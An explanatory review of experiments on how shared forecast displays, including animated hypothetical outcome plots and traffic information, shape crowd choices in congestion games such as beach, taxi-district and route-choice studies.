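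### Anticipation, confusion or inattention?

When a public display showed close to 22% at A, people divided about evenly between the locations. Everyone may have chosen at random, but the even split could also have occurred if half the people followed the display and the other half avoided the location they expected followers to crowd into. Kayongo and colleagues suggest studying this with economic models in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think.

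Of those who described a strategy for the public displays, 32% of bar users and 24% of HOP users mentioned how other viewers would react. People who misunderstood the payoffs or paid little attention would probably have done so with both the private and public displays, so those problems alone can't easily explain why making the display public changed their choices.

But the public version is also harder. Enke and Graeber found that people who are unsure of the best decision give answers closer to the middle. This could move choices towards an even split even if nobody predicted what others would do. Participants also estimated the chance that their chosen location would pay more, and their estimates were too close to 50% with both kinds of display. Even at the share where they were most accurate, the average error was nearly 20 percentage points. Participants were paid only for their decisions,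 though, so they may not have taken much care over the estimates.

The payoff table seems to have confused some people. It listed the points each location would give for different shares of people choosing A. Someone who thought all shares were equally likely would expect an average of 25 points at A and 50 at B, and would choose B whatever the display showed. About 15% of people with a public display described reasoning this way about the payoffs. The odds of choosing the location that looked better were 2.1 times as high when it was B as when it was A. When A looked better, people who reasoned this way could produce an even split if they were about as numerous as those who followed the display.

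Inattention is another possible explanation, since a third of the original participants failed the attention checks. Those who remained responded only weakly to differences in payoff. Each extra point of difference raised the odds of choosing the better-looking location by about 2% (*k* = 0.02 in the logit choice rule).

Showing people the same public display several times would help separate these explanations. People choosing as if by coin toss would change their answer about half the time, while consistent followers and avoiders would give the same answer each time. In this experiment, each person saw each share only once in each block.

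### A forecast that comes true

A display that takes people's reactions into account can predict their behaviour correctly. Let *g*(*y*) be the share of people who choose A when the display predicts that a share *y* will. Kayongo and colleagues call the display a visualization equilibrium if *g*(*y*) = *y*, so that the prediction comes true when people act on it. Such a *y* is a fixed point of *g*.

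Displaying the Nash equilibrium, in which 2/9 of viewers choose A, does not ensure that 2/9 will choose it. At that share, both locations have the same payoff, so viewers have no reason to prefer either one. In the experiment, about half chose A, so the prediction was wrong.

To see how a fixed point works, suppose that *g*(*y*) = 0.51 − 0.5*y*. A display of 15% leads 43.5% of people to choose A, and a display of 50% leads 26% to choose it. A display of 34% leads 34% to choose it, so only that prediction comes true. A designer who didn't know *g* could display 15% first and then keep replacing the number with the latest result. The displayed share would go from 15% to 43.5%, then 29%, then 36%, and gradually settle at 34%. If people reacted more than twice as strongly, the swings would grow.

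Kayongo and colleagues fitted a line to the actual choices of people who saw public displays. The fixed point was 0.34 for static bars (95% interval 0.32 to 0.36) and 0.35 for HOPs (0.33 to 0.37), so the type of display made hardly any difference. The average payoff at these shares is about 37 points, compared with 33.3 at the Nash equilibrium.

People who choose A could still do better by switching to B. When 34% choose A, choosing A earns 29.8 points and choosing B earns 40.4. If some of them noticed this and switched, the prediction would stop being accurate, and the designer would have to find a new fixed point.

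The higher average payoff also depends on this particular game. As Kayongo and colleagues point out, the best share for the group, 44%, is closer to an even split than the Nash equilibrium is. Anything that moves people towards an even split, including confusion, will therefore raise the average at first. An even split would pay 37.5 points, slightly more than the visualization equilibrium. But on Selten and colleagues' two roads, an even split would lower the average payoff from 10 to 8.5, because the main road can carry more traffic.

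### Does traffic information crowd drivers onto one road?

Traffic researchers have long worried that drivers will all respond to information in the same way. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* describes this problem as "concentration and overreaction", in which travellers who receive the same information make identical decisions, moving congestion from one part of the network to another.

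Noussair and Qiao (2025), in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*, report what happened when 48 groups of six people chose between two routes. Each group played 40 rounds under each of three conditions, in an order that varied between groups. In one condition nobody learned how the other route had done, in another half the group did, and in the third everyone did. Costs were lowest when four people took route *a*. The table covers the first two conditions that each group played, which gives 32 groups for each condition:

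| Who learned about the other route | Average cost, first ten rounds | Average cost, last ten rounds | Standard deviation of number on route *a*, first ten | Standard deviation, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Half | 4.57 | 4.44 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Everyone | 4.72 | 4.34 | 1.15 | 0.82 |

Compared with informing nobody, informing everyone raised trip costs at first and lowered them later, and both differences were statistically significant. The average number of drivers on route *a* was close to four in every condition, so the conditions differed mainly in how much that number varied from round to round. In Noussair and Qiao's simulations, the early swings came from too many informed drivers reacting to the same congestion at once. Informing only half the group limited this overreaction, but by the last ten rounds costs were lowest and swings smallest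 when everyone was informed.

Selten and colleagues also found a modest benefit in their much longer sessions. When drivers learned the travel times on both roads instead of only their own, the standard deviation of the number of drivers on the side road fell from 1.78 to 1.67. They also changed roads slightly less often, probably because they no longer had to try the other road to find out how busy it was.

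Ezaki and colleagues compared two kinds of daily message. Six of their groups saw the previous round's travel times on both roads. The other six saw a tip that named the less crowded road and a warning that many drivers might switch to it. If *x* is the share of people on one road, the average trip takes 60 + 160(*x* − 0.5)² minutes. Over many rounds, this becomes

60 + 160 × [(average share − 0.5)² + variance of the share].

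A group can therefore lose time because it favours one road or because the share of people on each road varies. If 20 people each choose a road by tossing a coin, the variance of that share is 0.25/20 = 0.0125, so the average trip takes 62 minutes. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, so neither message crowded people onto one road.

The warning had a very different effect on groups of 50 AI agents that all used the same language model. About 96% of them stayed on one road, and the average trip took 95 minutes. Nearly all the agents responded to the warning by avoiding the recommended road, whereas the human groups included some people who regularly followed the recommendation and others who regularly went against it. Ezaki and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't prove that this variety kept the human groups balanced. People could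 also respond consistently when one road was predictably better. In groups of five people and 15 agents, the agents nearly always crowded onto one road, and the people took the other 91% of the time.

Personal recommendations can fail too, because people may take advantage of others who follow the advice. In an experiment by Lu (2025), groups of five chose between a shared resource that could become congested and an uncertain alternative. Without intervention, an average of two people used the shared resource. Recommendations tailored to each person raised this to 2.5 and left people worse off, even though they followed 75% of the advice. Some people who were advised to avoid the resource used it anyway, betting that the others would stay away. A tax reduced average use to 1.4 people and made the group better off.

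Information about how many people are travelling can help them spread out. In *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand*, Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues give an example with two roads. A trip on the first road takes 60 minutes if the whole population uses it, and proportionally less if fewer people do. The second road always takes 50 minutes. Everyone travels on busy days and half the population travels on quiet days, and the two kinds of day are equally common.

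Two thirds of trips therefore happen on busy days. If everyone takes the first road, a driver who doesn't know what kind of day it is can expect a trip of 2/3 × 60 + 1/3 × 30 = 50 minutes, so switching to the second road would save no time. If a traffic service announces each busy day, a sixth of drivers switch to the second road on those days, and everyone's trip takes 50 minutes instead of 60. The average over all trips falls from 50 minutes to 43. Trips get shorter because drivers' choices are more spread out on busy days, when their variance rises from zero to 0.14.

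Griesbach and colleagues prove that announcing everything is always the best policy only on networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side. On other networks, drivers would sometimes have shorter trips if the service kept some information back. The proof assumes that drivers settle into an equilibrium after each announcement, which Noussair and Qiao's groups did not do at first.

*Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) cautions that participants in route-choice experiments are paid only for fast trips, whereas data from real roads show that saving time is not always drivers' main aim. If some drivers prefer a quiet road, for example, and stay on it even when an app shows a faster one, traffic could remain more spread out than in the experiments.

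### Inferring what people want from noisy choices

Some designers want to infer each person's preferences from the choices they make with a display. For example, an auction site might estimate sellers' costs from their bids. If the designer assumes that everyone makes the best response, they will mistake any randomness in the bids for differences in the sellers' costs.

*Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* tested this with 704 people who bid against a computer to sell an item. The lower bidder won and received their bid. Every participant's cost was 85 coins, so a correct method of inferring cost from all the bids would give 85. A dashboard showed either the chance of winning with each bid or the average profit sellers with various costs could expect.

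A simplified version shows how the inference goes wrong. Suppose the computer's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 coins. A seller with cost *c* who bids *b* wins with probability (150 − *b*)/100 and makes a profit of *b* − *c*. The best bid is (150 + *c*)/2, or 117.5 for someone with a cost of 85. A designer who assumes that sellers make the best bid will infer a cost of 2*b* − 150. If one seller bids 110 and another bids 100, the designer will infer costs of 70 and 50, although both are 85. The first seller would hardly notice the mistake, since a bid of 110 earns 10 coins on average and the best bid earns 10.6.

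In the experiment, people bid too low about 80% of the time, and many bid close to their cost whatever the dashboard showed. People bid better when they saw expected profit than when they saw the chance of winning, but with the best dashboard they still achieved only about 64% of the highest expected profit. Some said they recognized the best bid but went lower to improve their chance of winning.

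A second experiment supports this explanation. In one condition, people first practised on the same kind of display they used later, but with payoffs that involved no chance, and earned 71% of the best possible profit. When the payoffs then involved chance, they earned 60%, about the same as people who had not practised. Understanding the display better apparently did not remove their preference for a more certain win.

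When the researchers assumed that each person responded optimally to the others, their estimates of people's costs were too low on average and varied widely. Using a logit rule instead, which allows for noisy choices, reduced the error. Also accounting for people's dislike of risk cut the average squared error to about a tenth of its original size, though the estimated costs were still somewhat too low.

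## Does animating a shared forecast spread out choices over repeated decisions?

People in the two-beach experiment never learned how their choices had turned out, but a taxi driver who checks the same app every morning sees the results and can gradually discover how its forecasts go wrong. Zhang, Hartline and Hullman (2024) studied such repeated decisions in *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication*. Their participants played taxi drivers who chose 15 times which of three Chicago districts to search for passengers.

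The forecast showed where other drivers were likely to go and the chance of finding a passenger in each district. Some participants saw only averages, and others saw a hypothetical outcome plot (HOP) of possible mornings. The researchers expected averages to make choices vary less and HOPs to make them vary more, because HOPs would help people recognize that other drivers' decisions were not fixed in advance.

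### Thinking one or two steps ahead

Behavioural economists often sort the players of such games into levels of reasoning. A level 0 driver follows habit without thinking about anyone else. A level 1 driver makes the best response to level 0 drivers, and a level 2 driver to a mixture of level 0 and level 1 drivers. Every driver above level 0 believes that all the others reason at lower levels.

Zhang and colleagues assigned these levels instead of detecting them. The level 0 drivers were real Chicago taxi drivers, whose choices the researchers simulated from records of past trips. They told level 1 participants that no other driver would look at the display. They told level 2 participants that 40% of the other drivers would not look at it and 60% would, each wrongly believing they were the only one looking.

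Suppose there are 600 drivers and the display shows that West offers the best chance of a pickup. A level 1 driver goes to West. A level 2 driver expects about 360 level 1 drivers to do the same, so looks for a passenger elsewhere. In the main experiment, West was a best choice for level 1 participants on 13 of the 15 trials, while East was a best choice for level 2 participants on every trial.

### Fifteen mornings in Chicago

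To predict pickups, the researchers fitted a model to 2.1 million taxi trips:

ln(pickups) = *a* + *b* × ln(drivers searching),

where *a* and *b* differ between districts. If *b* is 0.5, for example, four times as many drivers find only twice as many passengers, so each driver's chance is halved.

Each trial used the records of one weekday at 9 a.m. The researchers simulated that morning 1,000 times, drawing each driver's district from the places where that driver had found passengers over the previous ten days. The HOP looped through the 1,000 results, showing each for 0.2 seconds, and the static display showed their averages. In both displays, wider lines led to districts with more drivers, and larger circles marked districts with a better chance of a pickup.

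With so many drivers, the numbers in the HOP can't have varied very much. If 600 drivers choose independently and a district attracts 200 of them on average, the standard deviation is at most about 12 drivers. The chances of a pickup may have varied more, since they came from a statistical model with errors of its own. Even so, the morning may have looked nearly as predictable to participants in the HOP as it did in the averages, which would make this a weak test of the researchers' idea.

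On each trial, participants chose a district and guessed how many drivers would search each one. Some then learned only whether they had found a passenger (bandit feedback). Others also saw how many drivers had gone to each district, next to the original forecast and their own guesses (full feedback). Participants earned $2 for taking part and 20 cents for every pickup.

The researchers tested level 1 participants first because they needed those participants' choices to score level 2. They scored level 1 participants as if every other driver were at level 0, and level 2 participants against a mixture of level 0 and level 1 choices. To work out what would happen citywide, they combined the choices of all three levels, with 30% of drivers at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 30% at level 2.

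### Who chose the best district?

The main experiment had 480 participants at level 1 and 361 at level 2. The table gives the estimates with their 95% intervals:

| | Averages | HOPs | Bandit feedback | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 chose the best district | 84% (71–93) | 80% (66–91) | 83% (70–93) | 80% (67–92) |
| Level 2 chose the best district | 61% (25–91) | 40% (18–80) | 40% (19–85) | 59% (26–90) |
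| Error in level 2's guesses about other drivers | No clear difference | No clear difference | 27.3 (23.8–32.2) | 19.0 (16.9–21.0) |
| Distribution shift | 4.4 (2.5–8.1) | 4.7 (2.5–14.1) | 5.7 (2.6–14.1) | 3.9 (2.4–6.3) |

The last two rows give the average distance drivers would have to move to turn the predicted pattern into the one that occurred. For the distribution shift, the predicted pattern is the one shown on the display. The scale depends on how the researchers placed the districts on a grid, so only comparisons between the values are meaningful.

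HOPs made little difference to level 1 participants, who only had to pick the district with the highest chance on the display. Their odds of choosing it were 5.25 to 1 with averages and 4 to 1 with HOPs, a reduction of 24%. That is close to the 29% reduction Kayongo and colleagues found with two locations.

At level 2 the odds were 57% lower with HOPs, although the intervals overlap widely. Kayongo and colleagues had suspected that animation makes other people's reactions harder to anticipate, and a larger effect at level 2 fits that idea. But level 2 participants guessed the numbers of other drivers about as well with either display. If HOPs did harm their choices, the reason may be how they used their guesses.

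Full feedback improved level 2's guesses about other drivers, which is the clearest effect in the table. It probably also helped them choose the best district, and it seems to have brought the city's traffic closer to the forecast.

Extra feedback helped less in *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, where people bid against a computer to sell an item. For half of their bids, sellers also learned what their cost would have been if their bid had been the best, which could have shown them that they were bidding too low. This did not reliably improve their bids. The auction dashboard was already accurate, but the taxi display was wrong for level 2 drivers, so full feedback gave those drivers information that the forecast lacked.

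### Two replications

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment twice. In one replication, 421 new participants saw the mornings in a different order. In the other, they changed the mix of drivers to 15% level 0, 35% level 1 and 50% level 2. They told 311 new level 2 participants that 80% of the other drivers were at level 1, and reused level 1 choices from the main experiment.

Averages and full feedback again seemed to help level 2 participants choose well, though the intervals overlapped in both replications. With more level 1 drivers to respond to, level 2 participants chose the best district more often than in the main experiment. The researchers think the crowd's direction was easier to predict when 80% of drivers followed the display. The exact numbers were evidently no easier to predict, because level 2 participants guessed them less accurately.

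Changes over time were less consistent, and what people appeared to learn depended on the order of the mornings and the mix of drivers. Level 2's guesses improved over the 15 trials in the main experiment but got worse when the order changed. With bandit feedback, the distribution shift fell over time in the main experiment. In the replication with more level 2 drivers, it generally rose, except among people who had both averages and full feedback.

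### Were the choices more spread out?

The researchers preregistered four outcomes: how often people made the best response, how accurately they anticipated other drivers, the share of possible pickups achieved and the distribution shift. None of these measures the spread of choices, although the researchers' prediction about HOPs was about spread. The wide intervals in the table show uncertainty about average rates, not the spread of choices. That uncertainty is partly due to differences between trials.

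With three options, a simple measure of spread is the chance that two randomly chosen people pick different districts, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. (With two options, it is twice the variance.) At level 1, if 84% of people choose West, the chance is 27% or 28%, depending on how the others divide between East and North. If 80% choose West, it is 32% to 34%. If the estimates are right, HOPs slightly widened the spread at level 1, but the intervals are also consistent with no difference.

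At level 2, the result depends on where people went when they missed the best district:

| Display | East | West | North | Chance that two people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, all misses in West | 61% | 39% | 0% | 48% |
| Averages, misses divided evenly | 61% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 55% |
| HOPs, all misses in West | 40% | 60% | 0% | 48% |
| HOPs, misses divided evenly | 40% | 30% | 30% | 66% |

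The same fall in best responses could raise this measure from 48% to 66%, leave it at 48%, or lower it from 55% to 48%. People who stop making the best response can all move to the same alternative.

There is some evidence that many of the misses were in West. The combined choices of the three levels sent more drivers there than the display had predicted. The researchers think that some level 2 participants ignored their instructions and followed the display, as level 1 participants did. Of 83 usable comments from level 2 participants, 13 described doing this or guessing at random. If most misses were in West, HOPs may have changed how well level 2 participants chose without changing the spread of their choices much.

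Learning can also widen and then narrow the spread, a pattern that an average over all the trials would hide. Suppose that everyone at level 2 starts by following the display to West, and that another 10% of the group switches to East for good on each trial. The chance that two people choose differently rises from zero to 50% after five trials and falls back to zero after ten.

Records of each participant's choices could show how much of the spread came from differences between people and how much from variation in each person's own choices. The researchers used a statistical model with a separate starting point and rate of learning for each participant, but they report averages for each display and kind of feedback.

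### Better choices, fewer pickups

Full feedback helped level 2 drivers but tended to lower the total number of pickups. Zhang and colleagues estimate that drivers achieved 90% of the possible pickups with bandit feedback (95% interval 86% to 94%) and 87% with full feedback (82% to 91%). Over the trials of the main experiment, this share rose slightly with bandit feedback and fell slightly with full feedback. In the replication with more level 2 drivers, it fell only with averages and full feedback together.

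For example, suppose 150 drivers are already in East, where at most 120 drivers can find a passenger, so each has an 80% chance. In North, each driver has a 60% chance, and a few more drivers would not change it. If 30 level 2 drivers go to North by mistake, they find 18 passengers, which brings the total for all 180 drivers to 138. If all 30 correctly choose East, 180 drivers share 120 pickups, and each has a 67% chance. The 30 drivers then find 20 passengers instead of 18, but the total falls to 120 because they take their passengers from drivers who were already there.

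If 60 level 2 drivers went to East, the chance there would fall to 57%, and they would do better in North. They don't foresee this because each believes no other driver thinks as far ahead. Zhang and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that as more level 2 drivers moved to East, North became a better opportunity that neither level 1 nor level 2 drivers noticed.

Drivers who never used the display (level 0) may have found fewer passengers while the others found more. In the combined results, full feedback raised the share of drivers who found a passenger by 1.7 percentage points at level 1 (95% interval −4 to 7) and by 3.4 points at level 2 (−3 to 10.4). Level 1 drivers could benefit because some of their competitors had left West. With the main experiment's mix of drivers, the overall share could fall despite these gains only if the share at level 0 fell by more than (0.4 ×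 1.7 + 0.3 × 3.4)/0.3 = 5.7 points. The intervals are too wide to establish that this happened.

Full feedback also made the forecast more accurate. Level 2 drivers left West, which the display had made attractive, for East, and traffic moved back towards the displayed numbers. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however people react to the predictions, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a smaller distribution shift would make drivers trust the display more, although they did not measure trust.

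### Limits of assigned beliefs

The feedback shown to level 2 participants never included other level 2 drivers' choices. Even full feedback showed them a city where 40% of drivers followed habit and 60% followed the display, so East always looked emptier than it would have been in the combined results. In a real city, drivers would find East more crowded than they expected and might try North. The researchers collected the choices in stages, so they could not observe whether drivers would make this switch or whether the total number of pickups would then recover.

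Participants' reactions didn't affect later forecasts, since every display came from the records of a past morning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, describes a loop in which a forecaster fits a model, releases it and then encounters behaviour that the model has changed. The taxi experiment covers only one pass through this loop at a time.

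When real groups played together in Noussair and Qiao's experiment, informing everyone raised costs at first but lowered them later, as drivers adjusted to one another. In their simulations, a driver in a group of six could save more than 1.5 cost units per trip by being the only one informed about both routes, when an average trip cost about 4.5. The saving was at most 0.5 if one other driver was informed, and there was none if three or more were.

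In the same simulations, drivers chose routes by a logit rule, in which a number like *k* set their sensitivity to past payoffs. When everyone was informed, average costs over 40 rounds were lowest at a sensitivity of 1.42. Drivers with a much lower sensitivity failed to use the better route, and those with a much higher one all chose it at once. If HOPs make people respond less strongly to a forecast, they could therefore help a group that overreacts and harm one that already responds too little.

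### When people form their own beliefs

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 have examined repeated decisions by people who were not assigned beliefs, but they did not compare HOPs with averages. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (*Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-day Network Flow Dynamics*, 2025) analysed an online experiment in which 268 people chose routes day after day. Early on, participants sometimes preferred the previous day's second-fastest route to the fastest one. More than a third of the participants interviewed described avoiding a route because they expected others to take it. Five standard traffic models that ignore such reasoning could not reproduce the participants' behaviour.

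Shen and colleagues also show that anticipation can keep drivers split between roads indefinitely. Suppose that yesterday, on two identical roads, 40 drivers who simply react to past traffic took road A, and 60 who try to think one step further took road B. The 40 stay on A because it was faster. Each of the 60 assumes that all the others simply react to past traffic, expects a rush from B to A, and so stays on B. The same split repeats every day, although any driver on B could save time by switching. The variance of choices is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, all of it between people. In the model, such patterns arise when drivers expect others to react much more strongly than they actually do. Depending on the roads, total travel time can be higher or lower than in the ordinary equilibrium.

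In Ezaki and colleagues' two-road experiment, 118 people answered a questionnaire after seeing daily travel times. Of these, 35 said they usually took the road that looked faster, and 62 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch. These answers fit the mix of followers and avoiders in their actual choices, although people's memories are weak evidence of how they chose.

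Repetition narrowed people's choices when the rest of the traffic was predictable. In the groups of five people and 15 AI agents, the share of people who took the road that most agents avoided rose from 62% in rounds 2 to 5 to 95% in rounds 31 to 40, which reduced the variance of their choices from 0.24 to 0.05. People did not need to estimate the share of AI agents accurately to learn this. Their average estimate was 69% in these groups, where the true share was 75%, but 63% in groups where the true share was only 25%.
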